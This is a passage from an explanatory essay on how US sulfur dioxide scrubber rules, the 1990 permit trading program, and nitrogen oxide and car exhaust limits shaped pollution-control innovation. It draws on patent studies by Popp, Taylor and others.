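| 1 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 90% | 0.8 |

A plant burning the cleanest coal in the table would have met the 1971 limit without any equipment, but the new rule still required it to remove 70 percent of the sulfur. In practice that meant buying a scrubber, which left a much smaller market for other ways of cutting sulfur.

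According to Popp, the 1990 amendments repealed the 90 percent requirement. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest generating units needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and most other coal plants came under the same rule in 2000.

### Why cheaper scrubbers still paid

Under the 90 percent rule, a new plant had to run a scrubber whatever it cost. The scrubbers in Popp's cost data averaged about $3.05 million a year to operate and maintain, in 1982 dollars. Even a modest percentage saving was therefore worth having, but the plant earned nothing by removing more than the rule required.

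Suppose a new nozzle gets 30 percent more scrubbing from each gallon of slurry. A plant could spray as much slurry as before and raise removal from 90 to 95 percent, or it could stay at 90 percent and spray about a quarter less. Under the rule, only the second choice would save money. The nozzle would then appear in the records as a cost reduction, even though it could have halved the plant's emissions.

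Permits give the plant a financial reason to remove more than 90 percent. If the plant would emit 50,000 tons a year without a scrubber, going from 90 to 95 percent removal cuts another 2,500 tons. At $100 a ton, roughly the low for permit prices in the 1990s, the extra removal would be worth $250,000 a year.

Popp adds that firms could cut costs without prompting a stricter rule. This claim is less certain, because EPA considers cost when it sets a standard, so cheaper scrubbing could also have justified a tighter limit. But a firm that cut its slurry costs gave the agency less obvious evidence for a tighter limit than one that reported 95 percent removal.

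### What Popp found

To measure invention, Popp counted US patents for sulfur dioxide control from 1900 to 1997. He combined them into a "knowledge stock" for each year t, which estimates how much useful invention plants could draw on at the time:

K(t) = sum over s of PAT(t − s) × e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1)))

PAT(t − s) is the number of patents granted s years earlier. The first exponential term reduces the weight of patents as they become obsolete, at a decay rate of 0.1. The term in brackets accounts for diffusion, the time a new invention takes to reach the market. With these rates, a patent has a weight of 0.22 in the year of its grant, 0.48 at its peak four years later and 0.13 after twenty years. Popp built a second stock from patents granted since 1990 to test whether they had a different effect.

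He then examined 180 scrubbers at coal plants and asked whether those installed when the knowledge stock was larger had higher removal ratings. He allowed for differences in emission limits, the price of low-sulfur coal and the sulfur content each scrubber was designed for. The ratings themselves differ sharply between regimes:

| | Older plants, scrubber installed before 1990 | Plants under the 1971 standard | Plants under the 90 percent rule | Other plants, scrubber installed from 1990 |
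|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scrubbers | 33 | 80 | 41 | 26 |
| Below 90% removal | 61% | 55% | 39% | 4% |
| Exactly 90% | 6% | 29% | 44% | 12% |
| Above 90% | 33% | 16% | 17% | 85% |
| At least 95% | 6% | 8% | 17% | 73% |

Under the 90 percent rule, 44 percent of scrubbers were rated at exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent exceeded it. Nearly all the plants with lower ratings had emissions low enough to qualify for the 70 percent option. Under the 1990s regime, 73 percent of scrubbers reached at least 95 percent.

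The plants in the first column were too old to fall under any federal new-plant standard, yet a third of their scrubbers were rated above 90 percent. Manufacturers could evidently supply such equipment before 1990, but most plants under the rule didn't buy it.

Popp's estimates for individual patents follow the same pattern:

| Effect of one patent, four years after its grant | Granted before 1990 | Granted since 1990 |
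|---|---|---|
| Increase in removal efficiency (percentage points) | 0.0003 | 0.024 |
| Annual saving in operating cost per scrubber (1982 dollars) | $4,077 | $6,445 |

The patent office granted about 66 scrubber patents a year from 1992 to 1997. Popp estimates that each year's patents together raised the removal efficiency of new scrubbers by 1.58 percentage points, compared with 0.02 points a year from 1979 to 1991, when the office granted about 71 patents a year.

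The earlier patents were still valuable. Popp estimated that one of them saved $34,883 per scrubber in present value over a 30-year life, or about $6.07 million across the 174 scrubbers in his cost data. American firms across all industries spent an average of about $1.5 million on research per patent. On these figures, the inventions made under the standard were well worth their cost, though they did not make the air cleaner. Popp's published 2003 version reports the same contrast between the two periods.

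### Other explanations for the cleaner scrubbers

The move to permits did not bring more inventions. Sulfur dioxide patents made up a falling share of all US patents, and the share did not recover after 1990. Popp tested whether this was because good ideas were running out and still found no significant increase after the law passed, although his model fit the data poorly. Demand for scrubbers may explain part of the decline. Bellas and Lange (2004), in *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation*, point out that the 1990 law widened the pool of possible buyers but made scrubbers compete with other ways of cutting emissions. Low-sulfur coal had also become much cheaper because railroad deregulation had lowered the cost of shipping it.

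So Popp's conclusion concerns the kind of invention, and there are several other reasons why scrubbers might have become cleaner after 1990.

Congress gave plants extra permits for installing equipment that removed at least 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) puts these bonuses at 3.5 million permits and notes that Congress again wanted to protect jobs in regions with high-sulfur coal. Some state regulators also promised utilities that they could recover the cost of scrubbers from their customers. These subsidies help explain why plants bought scrubbers, but not why so many chose scrubbers that removed 95 percent or more, since a plant qualified for the bonus at 90.

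The plants also differed between the two periods. Under the 90 percent rule, new plants had to have scrubbers. The first plants in the permit program were older, and their owners could choose whether to add one. Perino (2010), in *Price Discrimination Based on Downstream Regulation*, reports that none of the boilers the law named for the program's first phase had a scrubber before 1990, and only 22 had one by 1999. Frey (2008) found that plants with strict state rules and low expected installation costs were the most likely to add scrubbers. Owners who choose to add a scrubber may have more to gain from a very effective one than owners who are required to. Popp controlled for the sulfur in the coal and for other emission limits, but he had only 26 scrubbers from the 1990s regime and could not rule out other differences.

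Another possibility is that the important inventions came earlier and plants had no reason to use them until they could sell permits. To test this, Popp changed the decay and diffusion rates so that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years. Inventions from the late 1970s, when scrubber patenting peaked, would then matter most in the mid-1990s. The result hardly changed, with a patent from before 1990 adding 0.0011 percentage points at its peak and a later one adding 0.042.

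This check is less decisive than it looks, because Popp's model assumes that the earlier patents had the same effect throughout the period. If plants ignored those inventions under the rule and adopted them under permits, the model would average the two responses, and its estimate for newer patents might include some of the later improvement that came from the earlier ones.

Popp's measure of the newer patents adds to this problem. Regulation could affect both patenting and the choice of scrubber, so in his final comparison he replaced the actual knowledge stock with one predicted from coal prices, permit prices and a steady time trend. Anything else that rose steadily during the 1990s could therefore look like an effect of new patents.

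Grover (2012), in *Knowledge versus technique in SO2-saving technological change*, studied how power plants cut sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity under the permit program. He found that practical methods needing little new knowledge contributed more than knowledge from utilities' own research. His study covered all the ways plants cut emissions, including changing fuels, so his result doesn't contradict Popp's. But it makes it more plausible that some plants reached 95 percent with techniques engineers already knew.

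The ratings are therefore stronger evidence than the patent estimates. They show that plants clustered at the legal minimum when they gained nothing from extra removal, and went well past 90 percent when it earned them permits. It is harder to establish whether inventors changed their research as sharply as plants changed what they bought.

### Whether scrubbers became cheaper before 1990

*Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology* (Bellas 1998) contradicts Popp on costs, finding no significant progress in the technology. The combined cost of buying a scrubber and running it for 15 years did not fall significantly for scrubbers installed through 1992. The cost of running a particular scrubber did tend to fall as it aged, which suggests that operators were learning by doing.

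Lange and Bellas revisited the question in *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation* (2005), using data from 1985 to 2002. Scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but costs fell in a single drop soon after the law passed. They found no sign of earlier progress.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Popp found that before 1990, savings were smaller in the purchase price than in operating costs, so a measure combining the two could miss some of the improvement. In his model, costs also fall only when the knowledge stock grows. If new patents only replaced obsolete ones, average costs could stay level even though each invention was useful.

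Popp blames the steady time trend that Bellas used to represent technological progress. But Popp also used a time trend to predict the knowledge stock, so the same criticism partly applies to his method. His finding that the 90 percent rule encouraged cheaper scrubbers is plausible, but it is less secure than his finding that plants had little interest in exceeding 90 percent.

There is more agreement that costs fell in the 1990s. According to EPA, the cost of building a scrubber fell by more than 30 percent from the start of the decade to about 2001. Carlson and colleagues found that the cost of scrubbing fell by 50 percent, which EPA had not foreseen when it estimated the cost of the 1990 law. They also estimated that, at plants that switched to cleaner coal, technical change cut the cost of removing sulfur dioxide by about $50 a ton between 1985 and 1995, though Popp cites that figure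 alongside Bellas's work on scrubbers.

The cost of making a scrubber may have fallen more in the 1990s than scrubber prices did. Fewer than six companies sold scrubbers in an average year, and Perino found that they charged plants in the permit program higher markups than similar plants under emission standards. A plant under a standard would scrub only as much of its exhaust as it needed to comply, but a plant in the permit program could profit from scrubbing all of it. Scrubbers were therefore worth more to plants in the permit program, and sellers could charge them more.

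### Who keeps the savings

Electricity is a large part of the cost of running a scrubber. Lange and Bellas cite estimates that scrubbers use 0.7 to 2.3 percent of a plant's output, worth about $2 million a year per scrubber at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. They examined electricity use from 1996 to 2003, when some states were opening their power markets to competition. Scrubbers in those states used 30 to 45 percent less electricity as a result, depending on the model. The published version, *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage* (Bellas and Lange 2008), gives a range of 35 to 45 percent.

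Neither version found a similar reduction from permit trading. The data begin a year after trading started, so this is weak evidence about the switch from the 90 percent rule to permits. The 2006 analysis could compare plants in the first phase of the program with plants that had not yet joined, but it could not compare plants before and after the program began.

Competition gave plants a reason to make scrubbers more efficient, because they could sell the electricity they saved and keep the money. Under traditional regulation, a utility could generally recover its costs from its customers, so it gained little from greater efficiency. This complicates the usual account of innovation under the 90 percent rule, since most utilities in the 1980s were regulated monopolies. They had to own scrubbers, but many had only a limited interest in making them cheaper to run. The companies that built scrubbers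 may have had more reason to cut operating costs, if doing so helped them compete for orders.

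## How the 1979 coal-plant standard redirected research

Popp measured how scrubbers changed under the 90 percent rule, but the rule also changed which technologies were worth working on. In the mid-1970s, inventors were working on two main ways to keep sulfur out of the air: scrubbing the exhaust gas and cleaning the coal before burning it. After EPA issued the rule in June 1979, patents on coal cleaning fell sharply, while a cheaper kind of scrubber attracted more research. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces this shift as part of a longer history of sulfur dioxide control.

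### How high-sulfur coal shaped the rule

Taylor (2001), in *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities*, the dissertation behind much of that history, explains how EPA arrived at the 1971 limit. The agency had found that scrubbers could remove at least 70 percent of a plant's sulfur dioxide. Typical eastern coal released about 4 pounds per million Btu, so a scrubber would leave 1.2 pounds:

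4 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.2

Most new plants met this limit by burning low-sulfur coal, which came mainly from the West, so the mines under threat were in the East and Midwest.

The 1977 amendments came from what Taylor calls an unlikely alliance between environmental groups and the coal lobby. Environmental groups wanted new plants to emit less than 1.2 pounds. The coal lobby wanted to keep the 1.2-pound limit but have plants meet it with equipment, so that they could keep burning high-sulfur coal. Requiring every plant to remove a percentage of its sulfur suited both. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) that the congressional committee that wrote the final text named "maximizing the use of locally available fuel" as one of the law's purposes. *Environmental Rule Making in Action*, published in the policy magazine Resources before EPA had settled the details, pointed out that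 eastern mines were largely unionized while western ones were not, and that makers of control equipment also stood to gain.

EPA's air office first proposed 90 percent removal for nearly all coal. By January 1979, opinion in another EPA office favored lowering the limit from 1.2 to 0.55 pounds instead. Every new plant would have needed some control technology, but its owner could have chosen any mix of cleaner coal and scrubbing. The National Coal Association estimated that this limit would rule out at least 75 percent of the coal from Ohio, Illinois, Indiana and parts of Kentucky and West Virginia. The Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia. EPA kept the 1.2-pound limit and adopted the sliding scale from 70 to 90 percent.

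| Emissions without controls (pounds per million Btu) | Removal needed under the 1971 limit | Under a 0.55-pound limit | Under the 1979 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 45% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 86% | 85% |
| 8 | 85% | 93% | 90% |

The rejected limit and the final rule were nearly the same for coal in the middle of the range. The final rule was less strict for the dirtiest coal and much stricter for the cleanest, which removed most of the advantage of buying clean coal.

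Ackerman and Hassler (1981), in *Clean coal/dirty air*, called the result a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers." According to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, they thought the rule would cost consumers tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than the alternatives would. A strict rule for new plants can make the air dirtier by encouraging utilities to keep running old ones.

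Smith and Randle, an EPA official and a former colleague, replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* that this criticism fitted the proposal for 90 percent removal everywhere better than it fitted the final rule. EPA's consultants had projected that, compared with keeping the 1971 limit, the proposal would raise Midwestern emissions in 1995 by 171,000 tons a year, while the final rule would lower them by 186,000. But the projected decrease assumed that dry scrubbers would be much cheaper than wet ones. If they weren't, Midwestern emissions would probably rise under the final rule too.

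### What the patents show

To follow invention over a long period, Taylor and her coauthors asked the patent examiner responsible for sulfur dioxide control which patent classes he searched. This gave them 2,681 patents issued between 1887 and 1997. They also built a more precise set of 1,237 patents by searching the abstracts of patents granted from 1975 to 1996 and discarding irrelevant results.

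Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four of these patents a year, although the federal government had paid for research since 1955. After Congress passed the 1970 Clean Air Act, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. The jump is good evidence that inventors respond when regulation creates a national market. It doesn't show that a technology-based standard works better than a tax, which would also have created demand for controls.

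Taylor and colleagues then compared patenting with the timing of new laws and rules. In the smaller set, the periods around these events accounted for 64 percent of the year-to-year variation in patenting. Public research spending accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in the larger set. The experts they interviewed attributed one peak, in 1988, to a clean air bill that the Senate considered in 1987 but never passed. Inventors apparently responded to rules they expected as well as to rules already in force.

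Those percentages make the contrast between regulation and research spending look clearer than it is. The researchers had to decide how long inventors would respond to each event, and their smaller dataset covered only about twenty years. They could not obtain private research budgets, and their public figures left out research on coal cleaning. Public research can also help an industry without producing many patents. In 1972, for example, EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant in Kentucky, and Taylor and colleagues consider this facility key to the scrubbers now used around the world. The standard itself also led to some of the public research, since EPA later increased its research spending partly because utilities were resisting scrubbers and it feared the standard might not survive repeated lawsuits.

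The evidence linking regulation to patenting is strongest for coal cleaning. In the dissertation, the timing of government actions explained about two-thirds of the variation in coal-cleaning patents but no statistically significant share in scrubber patents. The 2005 analysis found a strong relationship for scrubbers when it grouped them with several related technologies.

### The decline of coal cleaning

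A preparation plant cleans coal by crushing it and separating out the heavier particles of pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulfur. Sulfur chemically bound to the coal stays behind, and commercial methods removed less than 30 percent of the total sulfur. Under the 1971 limit, cleaning alone was enough for coal of up to about 1.7 pounds per million Btu. Cleaning also helped older plants that needed only a modest cut to meet state rules.

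Inventors filed more coal-cleaning patents every year from 1974 to 1978, and in 1978 they filed almost as many as they did for scrubbers. The number of coal-cleaning patents then dropped steeply and never returned to its earlier level. Taylor and colleagues conclude that researchers saw better prospects in scrubbing once the 1979 rule made cleaning insufficient for new plants.

The timing supports them, but the rule did not apply to old plants, where cleaning remained legal. Some of the experts told Taylor that utilities had realized around 1980 that cleaning would not meet their needs. One had spent 1978 to 1981 evaluating physical and chemical cleaning, with poor results. This disappointment might have reduced patenting even without the new rule. A shortage of public money is a less likely cause. EPA's spending on coal cleaning fell from $8.1 million in 1978 to $1.3 million in 1979, but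 the Department of Energy had a coal-preparation program of about $12.7 million by 1980.

Cleaning kept a small role at new plants because EPA counted it toward the required removal. If cleaning took out 25 percent of the sulfur, the scrubber had to remove about 87 percent of what was left instead of 90 percent. That reduces the scrubbing needed by about an eighth, according to the engineering formula Lange and Bellas used. A better cleaning method therefore still had some value, but much less than one that could replace the scrubber.

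Coal-cleaning patents rose again briefly in 1987, when inventors expected Congress to require cheap, moderate emissions cuts at old plants. The 1990 law let those plants use cleaned coal, but patenting did not recover. One expert pointed out that under permit trading, one more plant scrubbing out 99 percent of its sulfur dioxide could offset five plants that relied on cleaning. Low-sulfur coal was also cheap by then.

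Would more research on coal cleaning have been worthwhile? Smith and Randle collected cost estimates for each ton of sulfur dioxide removed, in roughly 1980 dollars:

| Source of coal | Cleaning | Scrubbing a typical coal |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest and northern Appalachia | $200 to $400 | $333 |
| Southern Appalachia | $700 to $2,800 | $1,031 |

They were defending EPA's rule and called the figures tentative, but the estimates for cleaning coal came from the same EPA specialist Ackerman and Hassler had relied on. Cleaning was sometimes cheaper, but not by enough to make up for how little sulfur it removed.

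The case for cleaning coal was strongest at old plants. If utilities had cleaned all the remaining coal they burned east of the Mississippi, they could have cut emissions by up to 2.4 million tons a year, about an eighth of what US power plants emitted in 1975. But spare cleaning capacity was less than a fifth of what this required, and Smith and Randle expected construction to delay much of the gain into the 1990s. Regulators could have pursued these cuts with a rule for old plants, without weakening the standard for new ones.

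Chemical cleaning might eventually have removed more sulfur, but patent records can't show what inventors would have found had they continued. US inventors held 91 percent of the coal-cleaning patents, partly because eastern US coal contains a lot of pyrite. German coal contains little, so German inventors were unlikely to take up the research that Americans had dropped. On the available evidence, the 1979 rule probably led inventors to abandon a technology with limited potential, but before anyone had fully explored the alternatives to ordinary washing.

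### Dry scrubbers and new collaborations

The lower end of the sliding scale gave dry scrubbers a market. EPA's cost estimates suggested that dry scrubbers could remove up to 70 percent of the sulfur more cheaply than wet scrubbers, and the agency set its minimum at 70 percent. Utilities had only begun to build three full-scale plants with the technology. A technology-based standard can therefore create demand for a new method if the regulator is willing to rely on forecasts. EPA also let some new plants meet more flexible requirements while they demonstrated other promising technologies. These permits covered up to 15,000 megawatts, about 7 percent of the capacity EPA expected utilities to add by 1995.

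Interviews and conference papers indicate that the rule encouraged work on dry scrubbers in the 1980s, when they reached 80 to 90 percent removal. Expected acid rain laws also increased interest, because dry scrubbers looked affordable for old plants. Market-based rules can also end a line of research. The permit program later ended hopes of a large market for dry scrubbers, because most companies found it cheaper to combine low-sulfur coal with a few very effective wet scrubbers.

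Researchers also began to collaborate more. Taylor and colleagues examined who wrote papers together for the SO2 Symposium, a conference that EPA had funded since 1973. Before the 1977 amendments and the 1979 rule, 20 percent of the ties between coauthors connected different types of organization, such as a utility and an equipment maker. Between the 1979 rule and the 1990 law, the number of ties and the share connecting different types of organization increased substantially.

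Taylor and colleagues attribute the change to the stricter standard and growing concern about acid rain. The standard could plausibly have had this effect, since utilities that had to own scrubbers had more reason to help improve them. But the utilities' research institute began sponsoring the conference in 1982, and that alone could have brought in more joint papers.

### What a guaranteed market achieved

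One company sold scrubbers to US utilities in 1971, and sixteen did by the end of the decade. The 1979 rule can't explain most of this growth, because ten of the sixteen had entered the market by 1974. From 1973 to 1976, 72 percent of new scrubbers went onto existing boilers, where state limits applied.

The requirement had a larger effect on new plants. About 10 percent of the coal boilers that started up from 1973 to 1976 had scrubbers, compared with 60 percent from 1977 to 1989. However, utilities built fewer plants during the 1980s, and US scrubber sales declined after 1983. Foreign regulation partly offset the decline. Germany adopted a strict acid rain program in 1983 and installed 35,000 megawatts of scrubbers in four years, a third of them under license from US companies.

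Despite demand for scrubbers, most vendors in the late 1970s had lower profit margins than large US industrial companies typically did. Analysts thought the vendors did less research than they would have in an ordinary market. Much of the improvement in scrubbers came instead from building and running them.

Early scrubbers corroded and clogged. Crews sometimes had to shut one down after a few days and clear the blockage with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. In the late 1970s, boiler operators usually also ran the scrubber, but during the 1980s utilities hired chemical engineers or trained specialists. A survey of 111 installations from 1986 to 1988 found that in 70 percent of them, scrubbers caused 1 percent or less of the plant's lost availability.

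Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on costs with records from 88 plants that had run wet limestone scrubbers for at least twelve years. Each time the total amount of electricity generated with these scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating, maintaining and supervising them fell to 83 percent of its previous level. If experience grows by a factor of n, this gives

new cost = old cost × n^(−0.27)

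Quadrupling experience lowers the cost to 69 percent of its original level, and an eightfold increase lowers it to 57 percent. Experience accumulates over time, so some of the decline may reflect better materials or new inventions. The changes in staffing and Bellas's evidence of learning by doing make learning a credible part of the explanation.

The cost of building a scrubber is harder to establish. Taylor and colleagues used five engineering studies that estimated it for a standard 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulfur coal and removing 90 percent of its sulfur dioxide. After adjusting for inflation and differences in design, they found the cost halved over about twenty years. It changed little from 1976 to 1980, then fell substantially from 1980 to 1990.

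Bellas found no such progress, perhaps because he studied real plants, where a difficult site or an expensive design can mask it. The engineering studies avoid that problem, but they estimate what a scrubber should have cost, which may differ from what owners paid. They still support Popp's view, against Bellas's, that scrubbers became cheaper before 1990.

### Why owners did not buy the best scrubbers

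Taylor and colleagues seem to contradict Popp's finding that inventions before 1990 barely improved removal efficiency. They report that the best wet scrubbers had reached 95 percent removal by 1989, and that most of the improvement came before the permit program.

Taylor and Popp disagree largely because they measured different things. In the dissertation, Taylor left out data points below the state of the art in earlier years, because they might have been dry scrubbers that plants had misreported as wet. The resulting curve showed what leading scrubbers could do, and the exclusions made it unlikely to fall. Popp kept the weaker scrubbers and examined what plants bought. Under the 90 percent rule, plants seldom bought a 95 percent model.

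Both results can be right because equipment makers learned to build better scrubbers while most owners had no reason to pay for them. Organic acids, for example, are among the additives that help scrubbers remove more sulfur dioxide. By the end of the 1980s, German companies were designing new scrubbers to use them, while US plants had added them only to existing scrubbers. In the 1990s, US designers included such additives and used more finely ground limestone, and some scrubbers removed more than 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide. Taylor agrees with Popp that the chance to earn permits made these more effective scrubbers spread faster.

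The methods also measure different kinds of progress. Popp tested whether patents improved sulfur dioxide removal, but much of the progress before 1990 came from a better understanding of the chemistry inside the scrubber, which engineers could share at conferences without patenting anything.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress the 1979 rule caused. On Taylor's curve, removal rose from about 70 percent in 1975 to almost 90 percent in 1980. Power plants take years to build, so few of the scrubbers running by 1980 could have been at plants subject to the new rule. Vendors may have been preparing for it, but they were also serving customers who faced state limits and the 1971 standard. After 1980, when the rule was in force, the leading scrubbers improved more slowly, from about 90 to 95 percent.

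Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history of scrubbers does not show permit trading to be better for innovation than traditional standards. They acknowledge the possible objection that trading arrived when scrubbers were already mature and had less room to improve. They propose a flexible but strict standard that regulators would review about every five years and tighten as technology advances. Scrubbers that removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide were available by 1989, so a review could have required new plants to match that performance.

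## Limits set beyond existing technology: nitrogen oxides and car exhaust

Under technology forcing, a regulator sets a limit that technology in ordinary use cannot yet meet, so firms have to develop or scale up something better. A tighter scrubber standard in 1989 would not have done this, because equipment already on sale could have met it.

The 1979 coal-plant rule went slightly beyond existing technology. Ashford and Caldart recount in *Environmental Law, Policy, and Economics* that the D.C. Circuit upheld it even though no lime scrubber at a plant burning high-sulfur coal had achieved the required removal over the long term. Congress took a much larger risk in 1970, when it ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by 90 percent within about five years. Limits on nitrogen oxides from power plants allow a clearer comparison, because Japan, Germany and the United States set them at very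 different levels.

### The firm's gamble and the regulator's

A regulator setting a forcing limit has no existing plant whose performance it can measure, so it predicts what firms could achieve after several years of work and what that would cost them. It then sets a limit near that level, a deadline that leaves time for the work, and a penalty for missing it. Carmakers faced a severe penalty because they could not legally sell new models that failed the standard.

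Whether a firm does the research depends on whether it believes the deadline. Suppose missing it would cost a carmaker 1,000 in lost profit, and a research program costing 200 has an even chance of producing a device that complies. If the regulator is certain to enforce the limit, research lowers the expected loss from 1,000 to 700. If the regulator might instead grant a delay that costs the carmaker nothing, and q is the probability of enforcement, research pays only when

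0.5 × q × 1,000 > 200

The carmaker must therefore think that the chance of enforcement is above 40 percent.

That chance depends partly on the other carmakers. A government is very unlikely to shut down an entire industry, but it can enforce a deadline that one company has shown it can meet. Firms that all dislike the limit would therefore gain by agreeing not to look for a way to meet it. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that a firm's success makes an existing limit enforceable rather than leading to a new one.

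If the regulator's forecast is too pessimistic, firms can comply with equipment already on the market, and the limit doesn't push them to develop anything new. If the forecast is too optimistic, no usable technology exists by the deadline, and the regulator has to delay the limit, weaken it or close plants. Delay is the least disruptive choice, but it penalizes the firms that spent money on research to meet the deadline.

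### Nitrogen oxides under lenient and strict limits

Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns, and they contribute to acid rain and ground-level ozone. A coal power plant can produce less of them by changing how the coal burns, for instance with burners that adjust the mix of air and fuel to lower peak flame temperature. *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies*, by Yeh, Rubin and colleagues, puts the reduction from such changes at 30 to 60 percent.

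Selective catalytic reduction costs more but removes 70 to 90 percent. The plant injects ammonia into the exhaust gas, which then passes over a catalyst, usually made from vanadium and titanium oxides. The ammonia reacts with the nitrogen oxides to form nitrogen and water. For nitric oxide, the main component, the reaction is

4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O

The limits for coal plants, as Popp (2006), in *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion*, reports them, differed by more than a factor of four:

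| Rule | Limit (pounds per million Btu) |
|---|---|
| United States, 1970 law | 0.7 |
| Japan, 1974 | 0.5 |
| United States, 1977 law | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Germany, 1983 | 0.16 |
| Japan, 1987 | 0.33 |
| United States, 1990 law | as low as 0.40 to 0.46 by 2000 |
| Northeastern US states, 1999 | 0.2 |
| Northeastern US states, 2003 | 0.15 |

If a boiler's exhaust would otherwise contain 0.6 pounds, combustion changes that removed 40 percent would leave 0.36. That meets every national US limit in the table but is more than twice the German limit. A catalyst that removed 80 percent would leave 0.12.

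Japan fits this pattern less well. Its 1974 limit was only slightly stricter than the later American one, which plants could meet with better burners. But *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies* (Popp, 2004) explains that Japan also required further cuts in polluted regions. Japan applied its limits to existing plants as well. The national limit therefore probably understates the pressure on many Japanese plants.

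Japanese utilities began using catalysts at oil and gas plants in 1977 and at coal plants in 1980, but no American coal plant had one until 1993. By 2000, 59 percent of Japanese coal-fired units and 52 percent of German ones treated their exhaust for nitrogen oxides, compared with less than 4 percent in the United States.

### Where the inventions came from

Yeh and colleagues collected 5,071 US patents relevant to nitrogen oxides from power plants and other stationary sources. Inventors filed about 10 a year before 1970, about 100 a year from 1971 to 1984, and 165 a year from 1985 to 2000.

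To compare countries, Yeh and colleagues divided each country's share of patents on exhaust treatment by its share of all US patents. A country with 20 percent of exhaust treatment patents and 10 percent of all US patents would score 2. Japan's score was high in the mid-to-late 1970s and Germany's in the mid-to-late 1980s, which matches the timing of their rules. The American score did not rise similarly, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that US companies could license mature technology from Japan and Germany once they needed it.

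Popp examined records from all three countries' patent offices and found that inventors responded mainly to rules at home. German inventors filed 27 German patent applications for exhaust treatment in 1983 and 149 in 1985, while foreign inventors' applications rose only from 12 to 24. German inventors sought protection for 46 percent of their 1985 inventions in Japan but only 17 percent in the United States, where there was little market. The limits also affected which technology they worked on. German inventors never filed more than 5 US patents a year on combustion changes, but filed as many as 29 a year on exhaust treatment.

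Popp disagrees with Yeh and colleagues about American inventors. In Popp's data, American inventors filed 6 patents on exhaust treatment in 1982 and 68 in 1990, when Congress was finishing a new clean air law. The disagreement may arise partly because Yeh and colleagues used a relative score. Foreign inventors also filed more patents around 1990, so the American share could stay level while the number of American patents rose. The two analyses also used different patent classifications.

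The American surge is still surprising, because most plants could meet the national limits in the 1990 law by changing how they burned fuel. Popp thinks new standards for other industries started the surge. California's very strict limits for the Los Angeles area, which began in 1991, may have added to it.

The German limit was also less risky than it looks, since Japanese plants had already shown that catalysts worked. German engineers still had to adapt them to exhaust with more sulfur and ash. Their government supported research and offered tax benefits that favored German-made catalysts, so the inventions that followed were not due to the limit alone.

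### How much cheaper catalysts became

Yeh and colleagues compared engineering estimates for a catalytic system at a standard new 500-megawatt plant in the United States. Each time catalytic capacity at the world's coal plants doubled, the estimated construction cost fell by 14 percent and the operating cost by 42 percent. At those rates, three doublings would cut construction costs by 36 percent and operating costs by 80 percent.

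Most of the savings came from the catalyst. Its US price, adjusted for inflation, fell from $830 per cubic foot in 1987 to $220 in 2000. Studies in the 1980s normally assumed that a catalyst would last one year, but by 1997 the industry expected about nine.

Some of this decline came from correcting overly pessimistic estimates rather than from better technology. American engineers had feared that high-sulfur coal would ruin the catalysts, so they had assumed larger and more expensive systems than plants turned out to need.

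Lower prices alone did not lead to widespread use of catalysts. Popp's 2006 analysis covered 996 American coal-fired boilers from 1990 to 2002. The share with combustion changes rose from 16 to 76 percent, but fewer than 10 percent had exhaust treatment in 2002. In the northeastern states with the strictest limits, 23 percent had it. Regulation affected adoption far more than anything else Popp measured, although plants in those states could also trade permits.

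Popp also found that American firms had to do their own research before power plants adopted foreign advances. A country that waits for others to invent a technology may therefore save some of the cost, but should still allow time to adapt it. Plants also tended to delay buying when they expected the technology to improve.

### The 90 percent cuts for cars

The 1970 Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association MECA. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the law could stop car production and do "irreparable damage to the American economy."

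The law let EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. EPA refused to do so, but in 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent that decision back to the agency. The court considered what would happen if EPA enforced the deadline strictly and a major carmaker failed to meet it. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) cites the case as an example of the uncertainty that makes companies fall back on existing technology.

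EPA then set weaker interim standards for 1975 models, and in 1977 Congress postponed the final ones. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, give the details:

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Revised limit | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 |
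| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 |

Only the nitrogen oxide limit became permanently weaker in these revisions, from a 90 percent cut to about 75 percent.

The interim standards were still strict enough to make carmakers change their technology. Carmakers had preferred to modify their engines, but in 1975 most of them installed catalytic converters, which oxidize carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust. The law did not require a particular device, and Honda and Chrysler tried to comply with new engine designs instead. Around 1980, carmakers introduced "three-way" converters, which also removed nitrogen oxides and relied on electronics to control the mix of air and fuel.

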